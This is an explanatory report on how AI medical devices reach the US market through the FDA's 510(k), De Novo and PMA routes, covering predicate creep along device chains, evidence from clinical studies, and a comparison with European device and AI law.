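# 510(k) clearance, predicate devices and the regulatory routes for AI medical devices

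## How the FDA's three routes work, and why most AI devices take 510(k)

In the United States, a medical device of more than trivial risk normally needs authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can be sold. There are three routes to authorization. The most common is the 510(k), a notice named after a section of the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in which the maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate device. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device. If a new kind of device has no predicate, its maker can request De Novo classification, which the FDA may grant if the device's risk is low or moderate. High-risk devices need premarket approval (PMA), for which the maker must show safety and effectiveness with evidence from the device itself.

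The FDA has no separate route for AI-enabled devices. These are medical devices, often software alone, whose medical function relies on AI, mostly machine learning. Examples include programs that mark possible tumours on a mammogram or move a scan with signs of a stroke to the top of a radiologist's queue. Nearly all AI-enabled devices have reached the market through 510(k). Lawyers and doctors were arguing long before most of these programs existed about whether 510(k)'s comparison with an older product is a good enough check, and the argument over AI devices is largely a continuation of that debate.

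Congress intended 510(k) as a temporary measure, according to the device lawyer Jeffrey Shapiro's *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014). The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 required the FDA to sort every existing type of device into risk classes. In the meantime, they allowed new devices that matched old ones onto the market, so that products already on sale would not gain an unfair advantage. The sorting took 14 years, and 510(k) became the main route to market. In 1990 Congress wrote the FDA's working definition of equivalence into the statute. It also let makers cite a recently cleared device without building a chain of comparisons back to a product from 1976, and practically every AI clearance now depends on that change.

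### Classes and controls

A device's class determines how much evidence the FDA requires before sale. Class I covers the simplest products, such as the nasal tube that delivers oxygen. For these, the FDA relies on general controls, which apply to every device and require the maker to register with the agency, list its products, follow good manufacturing rules, and report injuries and malfunctions. Most class I devices need no premarket review.

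Class II covers a wide range of moderate-risk devices, including dialysis machines. General controls are not enough for these devices, but the FDA knows each type well enough to write special controls for it. These may be performance standards, patient registries, surveillance after sale, or tests that every maker of that type must run. Class III covers devices, such as replacement heart valves, that sustain life, matter greatly to health or could do unreasonable harm, and whose risks the FDA cannot yet manage with such controls. Their makers need premarket approval (PMA), which typically involves a clinical trial, a panel of outside advisers and a factory inspection.

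The FDA assigns classes to types of device. A 510(k) finding of equivalence places a product in a type that the FDA has already put in class I or II, and also ties it to a particular earlier device. A new device that fits no such type starts in class III by default, however harmless. The De Novo route can move such a device into class I or II. The FDA weighs the new type's probable benefits against its probable risks, decides which controls would contain those risks, and writes a new classification. Makers of later devices of that type can then use 510(k).

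Most AI devices are in Class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), by Petrick, Chen and other FDA staff, places most image-processing devices there, with or without AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports the same for AI devices generally.

### The test for substantial equivalence

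FDA reviewers work through a flow chart, which Shapiro sets out decision by decision.

A 510(k) review begins with the predicate, which must be legally on the market. It can be a device that the FDA has cleared, granted De Novo or moved down from class III, or one that was on sale before the 1976 law and still awaits a final rule. A device that the FDA has taken off the market cannot be a predicate. A maker may cite several predicates to combine their features, but the new device must pass the whole substantial equivalence test against each one. Without a valid predicate, the maker must use De Novo or PMA instead.

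The FDA next considers intended use, which is what the device is for in general terms. The specific diseases and patients named on the label (the "indications") may differ somewhat from the predicate's if the difference raises no new safety or effectiveness questions. The FDA has considerable discretion in deciding which differences change the intended use. Cytori Therapeutics compared its device for extracting stem cells from fat with devices that harvest cells from blood and bone marrow, and described the use of all of them as deriving cells from tissue. The FDA held that the kind of tissue was part of the use, so the uses differed and the application failed. A federal appeals court deferred to the agency in 2013.

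If the use is the same, reviewers compare the devices' technology, including design, materials, energy source and software. If the technology is identical, the new device is cleared. That seldom happens, so reviewers usually go on to ask whether the differences raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. In an FDA example, one device keeps a patient's airway open from inside the throat, and another does so by applying suction to the outside of the neck. The second device fails this step because continuous suction on the neck could affect nerves, a risk that nobody had to consider for the first. A knee implant with a new coating passes because reviewers still need to know the same things about it, namely whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays fixed.

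The FDA accepts non-AI predicates for AI devices. AI software can pass this step with a conventional predicate because the test is whether the two devices raise the same questions, and they can do so even if they work in completely different ways. For example, one program may have learned its rule from thousands of scans, while an engineer wrote the other's. If both measure the volume of a heart chamber, reviewers want to know how far off each program's measurements are, and for which patients.

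Finally, reviewers consider performance data. They check whether sound methods exist for testing the differences, and then whether the results show the new device to be at least as safe and effective as the predicate. If the methods are unacceptable or the results are weak, the 510(k) fails, but a maker that only lacked data can add it and file again. Shapiro notes that repeat submissions are not unusual. The FDA reported in 2014 that its main device office asked for clinical data in fewer than 10 percent of the submissions it reviewed. That office did not handle radiology, so the figure is a poor guide to AI devices. For imaging software, Petrick and colleagues describe "standalone" testing, in which the program runs on stored cases with known answers, and reader studies, which the FDA generally requires when a clinician has to interpret the output.

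### How many devices take each route

By the end of 2025, 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's public list (96.2 percent) had come through 510(k), according to Lee and Youn (2026) in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. They counted authorizations, so a product can appear more than once if the FDA also authorized a new version. Most of the rest came through De Novo. For devices authorized up to 2023, *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, gives shares of 96.7 percent for 510(k), 2.9 percent for De Novo and 0.4 percent for PMA. The consultancy Innolitics found a similar split for April to June 2026, with 84 clearances through 510(k) and 2 De Novo grants.

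The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices keeps growing. The FDA recorded an update on 4 September 2026 in its news log, *CDRH New* (2026), and IntuitionLabs found 1,614 entries in that edition, with the latest decision dated 29 June. In the introduction to the list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA calls it "not a comprehensive resource" and says it finds devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, or by their classification. A device whose summary never mentions machine learning may therefore not appear. Some devices are also added late. The October 2023 edition had 691 devices, while the September 2026 edition has 807 with decisions up to the same day, so the earlier edition had missed about one in seven.

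A share of 96 percent sounds like a finding about AI. It mostly isn't. Of all devices that needed premarket review, AI or not, about 98 percent came through 510(k) in the figures that Shapiro cites. AI makers may even use De Novo a little more than others do. For every De Novo request in fiscal 2025 the agency received about 60 510(k)s, going by the totals in the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. Among AI devices authorized in 2024 the ratio was nearer 18 to one. (The comparison is rough, since one figure counts submissions and the other successes.)

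### Why 510(k) dominates

The default rule explains much of why most AI devices take 510(k). A device without a predicate starts in class III, and its maker has to argue for a lower class, so a maker with a plausible predicate has good reason to use it. AI makers often have one. Lee and Youn point out that established manufacturers of imaging equipment added AI software to machines they already sold. A scanner whose new version uses a neural network to sharpen its images is still a scanner, so the previous model is the obvious predicate. IntuitionLabs credits GE HealthCare with 120 authorizations in radiology AI and Siemens Healthineers with 89, far more than any specialist AI company.

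In January 2020 the FDA also moved some AI software from class III to class II, namely certain computer-aided detection programs, which mark suspect areas on an image. The order covered programs that look for breast cancer on mammograms, and lung nodules and tooth decay on X-rays (Ridley, *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software*).

The routes also differ in time and cost. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined the 168 AI devices that the list showed for 2024 when the study consulted it. The median time from submission to authorization was 151 days for 510(k) devices and 372 days for De Novo devices. The official targets are shorter, at 90 and 150 days, because they count only the FDA's own review days and exclude the time a maker takes to answer a request for more information,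 which can be up to 180 days. The fees below come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply to fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. They are 10 percent higher than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

| | 510(k) | De Novo | PMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI devices authorized in 2024 (Almarie and colleagues) | 159 | 9 | 0 |
| Median days from submission to decision | 151 | 372 | – |
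| Standard fee, fiscal 2027 | $28,653 | $191,020 | $636,732 |
| Fee for a small business | $7,163 | $47,755 | $159,183 |

Later editions of the list have 235 decisions for 2024, so the review times cover about seven in ten of that year's known devices. They also don't show how long the same device would have taken on the other route. De Novo devices are new by definition, and some of the extra seven months presumably reflects real uncertainty about them. Still, a company that chooses De Novo over 510(k) faces a fee nearly seven times as high and a much longer wait. For most applicants, the fee is probably a smaller worry than the cost of designing and running the studies that a first-of-its-kind device needs.

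### One device type from its beginning: stroke triage

Viz.ai's stroke software is an example of how a single De Novo grant leads to dozens of clearances. The software checks CT scans of the brain's blood vessels for signs that a large one is blocked. If it finds them, it alerts a stroke specialist directly while the radiologist reads the scan as usual. This is meant to save time, because minutes matter in such a stroke. The software had no predicate, so Viz.ai filed a De Novo request (DEN170073), which the FDA granted in 2018. The grant created a new class II device type called radiological computer-aided triage and notification software.

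Petrick and colleagues describe the device type as software that helps to prioritize time-sensitive cases by analysing medical images, so it is not limited to strokes or to CT. Suppose a second company has a program that flags bleeding in the brain. It can legally use Viz.ai's software as its predicate. The two programs have the same intended use at the level that matters, which is to bring an urgent scan to someone's attention sooner. Their algorithms and findings differ, but reviewers ask the same questions about both: how many urgent cases the program misses, how many false alarms it raises, and how quickly it sends the alert. The review therefore depends on performance data, and the special controls specify what kind the company must provide. Once cleared, the second company's program can be the predicate for a third.

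By October 2023 the FDA had cleared 67 triage devices, all of which trace back to Viz.ai's. Only Viz.ai's device had to go through De Novo. At today's rates, each company that came later would save more than $160,000 in standard fees alone, and the first company gets no payment from competitors who build on its grant. Even so, 81 percent of those who sent the FDA De Novo requests in fiscal 2025, for devices of every kind, qualified as small businesses, compared with 51 percent for 510(k).

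The family also illustrates critics' worry about "predicate creep". Each device is compared only with its predicate, so many small changes can add up to a device very different from the first.

### The case for comparison, and the Institute of Medicine's objection

Shapiro, whose firm practises FDA law in Washington, makes perhaps the best case for the 510(k) route, comparing it to common law. In common law, earlier decisions settle most of a dispute, so the judge can concentrate on what is new. In the same way, a 510(k) focuses testing on the differences between the new device and the old one. Shapiro thinks this is scientifically reasonable as well as cheap for moderate-risk devices, because one can usually examine different aspects of them separately. For example, a change in either electrical safety or mechanical strength need not mean re-examining the other.

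This is less clearly true of a neural network. Retraining a network to do better on one group of patients can make it do worse on another, and nobody can tell from the design which parts of its behaviour have stayed the same. For AI, the argument is weakest where it relies on a device having separate parts. A better defence of Shapiro's position would be that the FDA can retest the whole program on stored cases, which is far easier than repeating a trial of an implant.

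The argument from special controls carries over more easily. When the FDA grants a De Novo request, it has examined one device closely and can turn what it learned about the risks into tests that makers of all later devices of that type must run. This hardly happens under PMA, because the law forbids the FDA to rely on the data in one company's approval when it reviews another's, unless the first company consents, usually for money. Each applicant has to prove its device from scratch, and much of the review can be spent deciding what counts as proof. Shapiro allows that this burden may be justified for class III. For programs that reorder a radiologist's queue, separate approvals for 67 products would repeat a great deal of work. Makers would also have a reason not to improve a working product, because changes would be so expensive.

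The Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises on health policy, had reached the opposite conclusion in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a report the FDA had requested. Its committee held that finding a device equivalent to an earlier one does not establish that it is safe. Knowing that device B is as safe as device A is reassuring only if somebody has established that A is safe, and no one had systematically reviewed the individual class II devices on sale in 1976, from which the chains of predicates began. The committee thought no reform could fix this while the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device, and it wanted the process replaced.

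Shapiro answers that the committee described 510(k) as it worked in the early 1980s. Since the 1990 law, reviewers have had to find a device with new technology "as safe and effective" as its predicate, often from thousands of pages of data. That seems to describe what reviewers do accurately, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the comparison still depends on the predicate being safe and effective. Shapiro also argues that the old device types have been used for decades, that the committee itself saw no public-health crisis, and that the FDA would know if there were one. This last claim is doubtful for AI, because a tumour that the software fails to mark looks much like one that the radiologist overlooked, and may never be reported to the FDA as a device problem. The FDA conceded something similar in April 2026, when it cited the limits of monitoring after sale in refusing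 to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k), as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

The strength of the Institute's objection depends on where a chain of predicates starts. The classifications of the 1980s came from panels that considered types of device in general, mostly without examining particular products. An AI program cleared by comparison with conventional software of one of those types relies on that limited review. The triage devices have a stronger starting point because the FDA weighed the benefits and risks of Viz.ai's software itself, though only for that program and one kind of emergency. How much that review supports a device many comparisons later depends on what changed along the way.

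## Whether chains of predicates drift away from the original device

Predicate creep is the build-up of small changes along a chain of 510(k) devices. The changes can be to a device's technology or to which part of the body it is for.

### Origins in implants and surgical robots

*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) reviews earlier studies of hip implants, surgical meshes and other hardware. One of these studies concerned DePuy's ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant that combined three features. DePuy could point to a different earlier device for each feature, so the implant went on sale without a clinical trial of the combination. It was later recalled because it shed particles.

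Lefkovich and Rothenberg traced the predicates of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. They found a family of 50 devices with 15 product codes, which the FDA assigns to narrow types of device. The family includes a 1981 unit for freezing tissue, ultrasonic cutting tools and a surgical sponge. The robot took over functions from separate instruments, so much of the change came from combining several predicates rather than from gradual drift along a single chain.

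That makes the robot an imperfect guide to AI devices, most of which don't combine predicates. Of the AI devices cleared in 2024 whose predicates Almarie and colleagues could identify, 81 percent relied on a single one. Lefkovich and Rothenberg also don't treat creep as bad in itself, since without some of it no 510(k) device could improve on its predicate. They did not test whether the robot's chain of predicates made it less safe.

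### How small losses could add up

In a hypothetical chain of programs that look for tumours, the original finds 90 percent of them. The FDA accepts a second program, which finds 88 percent, as equivalent to the first, and then a third, which finds 86 percent, as equivalent to the second. After five such steps, the newest program finds 80 percent and misses twice as many tumours as the original, although no reviewer saw a gap of more than two percentage points.

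The law requires a device with new technology to be as safe and effective as its predicate, which on paper forbids even the first step of drift. But in the FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023), the agency accepts that a new device's balance of benefits and risks need not be identical to its predicate's. Most tests also can't detect a drop of two percentage points. If a program finds 88 of 100 tumours in a test, the margin of error is about six points either way, so the result can't show whether the program is worse than one that finds 90 percent.

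Special controls can stop such a decline before the software becomes useless. The FDA requires evidence that clinicians do better with the program than without it for two kinds of imaging software. These are CADx, which characterizes findings, and CADe/x, which both detects and characterizes them. Innolitics' *Transpara*, a database page on a breast-cancer program, reproduces the CADe/x rule. Each maker has to supply this evidence for its own device, and a weak predicate doesn't make this any easier.

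However, the rule doesn't require later devices to perform as well as the first. It sets no minimum sensitivity (the share of real cases that a program finds), so a program that helps its readers slightly could pass even if the original helped them a great deal. It also doesn't cover triage software, which has its own controls.

### What three studies of AI devices found

Three studies have traced the predicates of AI devices. The earliest, *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023), covered devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third came directly from predicates without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next, which the researchers regard as a safety concern. They found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself.

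Almarie and colleagues found a similar mixture for 2024. That year's clearances used 141 distinct predicates, of which 91 (64.5 percent) were AI devices. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the study counted a predicate as AI only if it was on the FDA's list, which is incomplete. Of the 141 predicates, 137 had come through 510(k) and four through De Novo. That split is about what one would expect, since 510(k) accounts for a similar share of all AI devices. But it means that in nearly every case the maker compared its product with a device that had itself been cleared by comparison with an earlier one.

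Two other numbers from 2024 bear more directly on creep. The median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years. At that pace a line of devices would go through four or five generations in a decade. And only 14 of the 141 predicates served more than one of the year's new devices. This matters because losses can't accumulate if many makers all compare their products with the same well-tested device. They can accumulate if each device is the predicate for just one successor, and the 2024 pattern looks closer to that. (A single year can't settle it, since a predicate may find more users later.)

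*Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed tracing. It covers the 98 computer-aided detection, diagnosis and triage programs for radiology that the FDA had cleared by October 2023, and follows each one's predicates back to the original device. It leaves out another 200 radiology devices that manage or process images. Of the 98 programs, 67 were triage programs descended from Viz.ai's stroke software, and six were chest detection programs descended from an older product called RapidScreen. The other 25 were for diagnosis (CADx) or for both detection and diagnosis (CADe/x), and descended from two De Novo devices, QuantX and OsteoDetect.

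By their count, six of eight CADx programs and four of 18 CADe/x programs had a different clinical function from the predicates their makers named. (Elsewhere they give the CADe/x total as 17.) They found no mismatches in the other two groups. That would make ten mismatches among 98 devices, fewer than talk of predicate creep might suggest.

But the count depends on how one defines a function. Only 31 of the 67 triage programs analyze brain scans, while Viz.ai's original program analyzes only the brain's blood vessels. At some point the FDA must have cleared a program for another part of the body with a brain program as its predicate. Youssef and colleagues don't count this as a mismatch, presumably because both programs do triage, though they do count it when a CADe/x program moves from bones to breasts.

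Youssef and colleagues also misdescribe the two original devices. They call QuantX a tool for mammograms, but according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *QuantX* reproduces, the program analyses MRI scans of the breast and is "not intended for primary interpretation of digital mammography images". More importantly, the regulation for OsteoDetect's device type covers "fracture, lesions, or other disease-specific findings", whereas they write that it covers suspected fractures and treat breast software as falling outside it.

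### From wrist fractures to prostate cancer

The line of devices that starts with OsteoDetect shows how far function can move in two steps. In 2018 the FDA granted De Novo classification to OsteoDetect, which it announced as software to detect wrist fractures in adults. The decision summary, of which Innolitics has a copy, limits the software to fractures near the wrist end of the radius, one of the two forearm bones, and warns that it is not designed to detect any others.

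Later the same year the FDA cleared Transpara, which marks possible breast cancers on mammograms. Its Dutch maker, ScreenPoint, named OsteoDetect as the predicate. In its published 510(k) summary, ScreenPoint acknowledged that the two programs look for different findings, in different images and in different patients. It argued that both help a clinician locate and characterize abnormalities while reading an image, and that the main risks of both are missed cases and false alarms. The FDA agreed that they were substantially equivalent.

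Transpara then became a popular predicate. Youssef and colleagues count eight breast programs that relied on it. In March 2025 it also served as the predicate for Siemens's Prostate MR AI, which looks for prostate cancer on MRI scans. The FDA (2025) published Siemens's comparison table, which lists the body part as "Breast" for Transpara and "Prostate gland" for Prostate MR AI. The table rates them "Equivalent" on the grounds that images of either can be put into a standard form that such software can process. This is a weak explanation of why a breast program is informative about a prostate program. Siemens had a closer match in ProstatID, a prostate MRI program that the FDA had cleared in 2022, but cited it only as a "reference device" to support the comparison.

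Lefkovich and Rothenberg suggest watching for changes of product code as a quick way to find creep. In this chain, the method would detect the move from bones to breasts, because OsteoDetect and Transpara have different codes, but it would miss the move from breasts to prostates, because Transpara and the Siemens program share a code.

Comparing the wording of summaries may not work any better. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai, 2021) used software to compare descriptions of all kinds of devices with those of their predicates, and found no clear change in average similarity since 2003. That is some evidence that the FDA has not loosened its standard for a single step, but steps of constant size still add up. Similar wording can also hide a change of function. For example, Siemens's argument for equivalence follows ScreenPoint's almost point by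 point, but with another organ in place of the breast.

### Whether broad device types answer the objection

The FDA evidently meant the CADe/x type to be broad, since the definition names several kinds of finding and scan. On this view, Transpara was a second member of a type that had always been broad enough to include it, so it did not drift away from the original device, and the requirement to test each member on its own task protects patients. Youssef and colleagues grant that such claims of equivalence may fit the FDA's current definition.

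The test results support this reply. In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software. The usual score is the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well they separate patients who have the condition from those who don't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for OsteoDetect, Transpara and two prostate programs, ProstatID (figures from Innolitics' *ProstatID*) and DeepHealth ProstateAI, which the FDA (2026) cleared in April with ProstatID as its predicate.

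| Program | Images | Cases in reader study | AUC without software | AUC with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OsteoDetect (2018) | Wrist X-rays | 200 | 0.840 | 0.889 |
| Transpara (2018) | Mammograms | 240 | 0.866 | 0.886 |
| ProstatID (2022) | Prostate MRI | 150 | 0.629 | 0.671 |
| DeepHealth ProstateAI (2026) | Prostate MRI | 247 | 0.626 | 0.724 |

The gains can't be compared across rows because the tasks and cases differ. DeepHealth also used a stricter version of the score, which accounts for whether readers locate the cancer correctly. The table does show that none of these makers relied on its predicate's results. To sell its mammography program, for example, ScreenPoint had 14 radiologists read mammograms.

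I think the reply succeeds for Transpara, although critics are right that calling two such different products "substantially equivalent" conveys very little about them. OsteoDetect, a wrist program, can't read a mammogram, so nobody could have tested the two side by side. ScreenPoint's evidence of equivalence was that both programs had improved their readers' accuracy in studies of similar design. OsteoDetect contributed a device type and a set of required tests, but its accuracy had almost no bearing on whether Transpara was any good. Patients didn't depend on the resemblance, because most of their protection came from the special controls, which would work much the same if the law required no predicate.

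The reply is weaker where a device seems to fall outside even a broad definition. QuantX's type is for "lesions suspicious of cancer". Youssef and colleagues report that EchoGo Pro, which looks for coronary artery disease on heart ultrasound scans, entered this line with Koios DS for Breast as its predicate. Both programs use ultrasound, but Innolitics lists the Koios program as an aid for breast lesions, and a narrowed artery is not a suspected cancer. A broad type can't justify that step unless one reads the definition so loosely that it excludes little.

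In *Is the 510(k) Pathway Robust Enough for the Era of AI?* (2023), the radiologist Hugh Harvey objects that the FDA puts a program that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays in the same category as one that flags brain aneurysms on CT, simply because both do triage. He argues that this ignores differences in clinical risk. The risks do differ, since the harm from a missed case depends on the disease, but it is less clear that the FDA ignores them. Reviewers can ask for higher sensitivity where a miss would be more dangerous, even within a shared category.

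### Drift in function and loss of safety

There is good evidence that function drifts along predicate chains, even after the corrections to Youssef and colleagues' account. Manufacturers' own summaries confirm the path from wrists to breasts to prostates. None of the three studies of AI devices provides evidence that devices become less safe or less accurate along the way. Testing this would require running several generations of software for one task, such as the breast programs that descend from Transpara, on the same set of cases.

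Public documents are a poor substitute for such a test. Of the 98 programs that Youssef and colleagues examined, 56 had summaries with no explanation of how the maker decided which test cases really showed the disease. Without that explanation, an outsider can't tell whether a sensitivity of 90 percent means the same thing for two different programs.

The few available results don't point to a decline. Tested without a human reader, ProstatID had an AUC of 0.710, and DeepHealth's program, its successor on the same task, had 0.819. The two makers used different cases, so this doesn't prove that the newer program is better, and one pair is little evidence about the hundreds of other chains. It does show that the decline in the hypothetical example is not inevitable. Companies also have a commercial reason to avoid a decline, since hospitals are unlikely to pay for a program that is visibly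 worse than the one they have.

### The FDA's 2023 draft guidances

In September 2023 the FDA proposed advice on which predicate a maker should choose and when it should supply clinical data. In the draft on predicates, the FDA encourages makers to prefer devices that still perform as expected and have no unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. Siemens's 2025 summary includes a statement of this kind about Transpara. Avoiding flawed predicates would keep some defects from passing down a chain, but it would not stop the chain from moving to a different organ or prevent a loss of performance too small for anyone to notice.

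The draft on clinical data describes four situations in which the FDA may ask for it:

- The new device is for a different disease or group of patients.
- Its technology differs in ways that matter.
- Laboratory tests can't settle whether it is equivalent.
- The predicate has turned out to carry a new or greater risk.

The last of these was not in the FDA's earlier guidance. It bears most directly on creep, because a maker could no longer count on matching a predicate whose weaknesses had since become known. The draft would probably change little for CADx and CADe/x software, as the special controls already require evidence that the software improves readers' performance. It could matter more for device types without such a requirement.

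In March 2025, a year and a half after its release, the FDA's draft guidance on clinical data was still marked "Not for Implementation". Even a final version would be a recommendation that neither manufacturers nor the FDA would have to follow.

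## What clinical evidence, recalls and the comparison with Europe show

A device's similarity to its predicate doesn't show how well it works, so whether 510(k) lets through AI devices that fail or do harm is a separate question. Europe is the obvious comparison because its device law doesn't require a predicate. A maker there has to show that its product meets general requirements for safety and performance before putting the CE mark on it. For most risk classes, a private company called a notified body checks the evidence first. In class I, the lowest, the maker certifies its own product.

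### AI devices in the United States and Europe up to 2020

In *Approval of artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices in the USA*, Muehlematter, Daniore and Vokinger (2021) compared the AI devices that reached the US and European markets between January 2015 and March 2020. For the United States, they read every De Novo and PMA decision and searched the much larger 510(k) database for terms such as "neural network".

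Europe had no public register of CE-marked devices, so the researchers searched national databases in six countries, using words like "algorithm" in the local language, and then checked news articles and manufacturers' websites. They wrote to manufacturers whose descriptions were unclear. They found 202 of the 222 US devices in databases, but only 150 of the 240 European ones. The rest of the European list depends on publicity, so it probably leaves out less publicized products.

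| United States | Devices | Europe | Devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 204 | Class I (maker certifies itself) | 85 |
| De Novo | 15 | Class IIa | 95 |
| PMA | 3 | Class IIb | 28 |
| | | Class III (highest risk) | 2 |
| | | Laboratory tests (separate classes) | 11 |
| | | Class unknown | 19 |
| Total | 222 | Total | 240 |

More than a third of the European devices had gone on sale without outside review, while the FDA had reviewed all 222 American devices. By that measure, 510(k) was stricter than the European system.

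The two lists had 124 devices in common. The paper gives this as 27 percent, but it divides by 462, the sum of the two lists, which counts every shared device twice. Counting each device once gives 338 (222 + 240 − 124), so 37 percent were in both markets.

Of the 124 devices that reached both the European and US markets, 80 reached Europe first. For the 116 that entered the US through 510(k), the CE mark preceded clearance by a median of 137 days. The gap was 166 days after the researchers adjusted for the maker's home country, size and other factors, so European companies launching at home first does not fully explain it.

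Muehlematter and colleagues suggest less rigorous European review as one possible reason for the time gap, but say this needs more analysis. The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril, in *Medical devices using AI/ML are poorly regulated*, goes further, arguing that the study reveals holes in the European process. The time gap alone can't show that. If 510(k) reviews then took about as long as the 2024 median of 151 days, a company that filed with the FDA on the day it certified itself in Europe would have had its European certification about 151 days before its FDA clearance. The study has no filing dates, so it can't distinguish a quick review from a late application.

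The 116 devices sold only in Europe might be more informative. If the FDA had rejected many of them, that would suggest it was screening out products that Europe let through, but their makers may never have applied. Large companies made 31 percent of the shared devices and only 8 or 9 percent of those sold in only one region, which suggests that the cost of entering a second market partly explains why some devices were sold in just one. Muehlematter and colleagues also cite an FDA report on 12 devices that only Europe had approved and that later proved unsafe or ineffective, but a list of one system's failures compiled by the other system's regulator is weak evidence of how often either system fails.

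### European rules since then

Those figures describe Europe's previous system, based on directives from the 1990s, which the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) replaced in May 2021. The MDR puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so a notified body has to examine it. Many of the 85 self-certified devices would now need outside review, although some older products can stay on sale under the previous rules until the end of 2028.

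A newer comparison by Freyer, Buch and colleagues (2026), *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, is consistent with this. It found 27 AI devices intended for intensive care in the United States and 15 in the EU, with six in both. Only one of the 13 European devices with a known class was in class I, and it was a platform for running other AI programs. Intensive care is a small and unusually risky field, so the mix of classes and the American lead may not hold in other fields.

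The MDR requires a clinical evaluation of every device, in which the maker assembles evidence that the device performs as intended. Makers can still use data from an equivalent product, but the two products must match closely in clinical as well as technical terms. The MDR doesn't specify how to study an AI device, according to *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*. Notified bodies can therefore differ in their assessments, as they did under the old directives, when makers could shop around among them. In May 2026 the European Commission adopted a regulation meant to make these assessments more consistent, which the industry association MedTech Europe (2026) welcomed.

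Researchers still have trouble finding out which devices are on the European market. Freyer and colleagues had to take one ultrasound system's risk class from a Slovak government database. The EU's own database, Eudamed, is supposed to make such searches unnecessary. Muehlematter and colleagues expected it to be fully working in 2022, but a Commission decision of November 2025 made only four of its six parts compulsory from 28 May 2026, including the registers of devices and certificates. The parts for clinical studies and safety incidents were to follow.

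The EU's AI Act will add a second set of rules. It treats AI devices that need a notified body as high-risk, which brings duties on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. It delays those duties for medical devices until 2 August 2028. Devices on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes substantially, according to another law firm, Cobalt.

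Before the amendment passed, the European Parliament and MedTech Europe wanted to move the AI requirements for devices into device law. The campaign group Health Action International warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would then keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties that go with it. The member states' governments insisted on keeping both sets of rules, and MedTech Europe acknowledges that they prevailed. However, they accepted a mechanism for limiting the AI Act where device law has similar requirements, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

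The dispute has moved to the MDR revision that the European Commission (2025) proposed in December 2025. The proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The Parliament's health committee has largely kept it (RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*).

### Clinical evidence for US devices

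Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices on the FDA's public list to a registered clinical trial. Twelve of the 34 had posted results. Only three devices had a trial whose main measure was something that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the other trials measured accuracy.

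Those numbers are very low, but the search probably missed some trials. The researchers found registrations through links in the FDA's summary pages, which usually wouldn't include a trial that began after clearance. They probably missed MASAI, a Swedish randomized trial with more than 100,000 women, in which radiologists read mammograms with Transpara, the breast program whose predicate was wrist-fracture software. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite MASAI's early results, but their tally includes no trial run only in one country outside the United States (the location of one trial is unknown). MASAI measures the cancers that screening finds and misses, which might not count as patient outcomes under their definition. It is still a much better test of Transpara than the 240-case reader study that supported the program's clearance.

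Abulibdeh and colleagues also had no comparison group of devices without AI. Few class II devices, with or without AI, have trials that measure survival, and not all of them need one. An accuracy test may be enough for a program that only takes measurements. The case for outcome trials is stronger for programs that find cancer, because some tumours would never have harmed the patient. A program that helps readers find more of these tumours can raise their accuracy but lead mostly to unnecessary treatment.

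Abulibdeh and colleagues describe two well-known failures. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many American hospitals used, missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis. IBM's Watson for Oncology often disagreed with local cancer specialists in Denmark and China. Neither product had gone through 510(k), although the paper describes Watson as FDA-cleared. If anything, they are examples of what can happen when hospitals use a program that no regulator has reviewed.

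Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, checked whether each device's public FDA documents report any clinical performance study at all, including tests on stored cases. Of the 903 devices listed up to August 2024, 505 had such a study (56 percent). According to the documents, another 218 had none, and there was no information either way for the remaining 180. Only 12 of the 505 studies were randomized trials and 41 were other prospective studies. About half had no stated design. Fewer than a third reported separate results for men and women.

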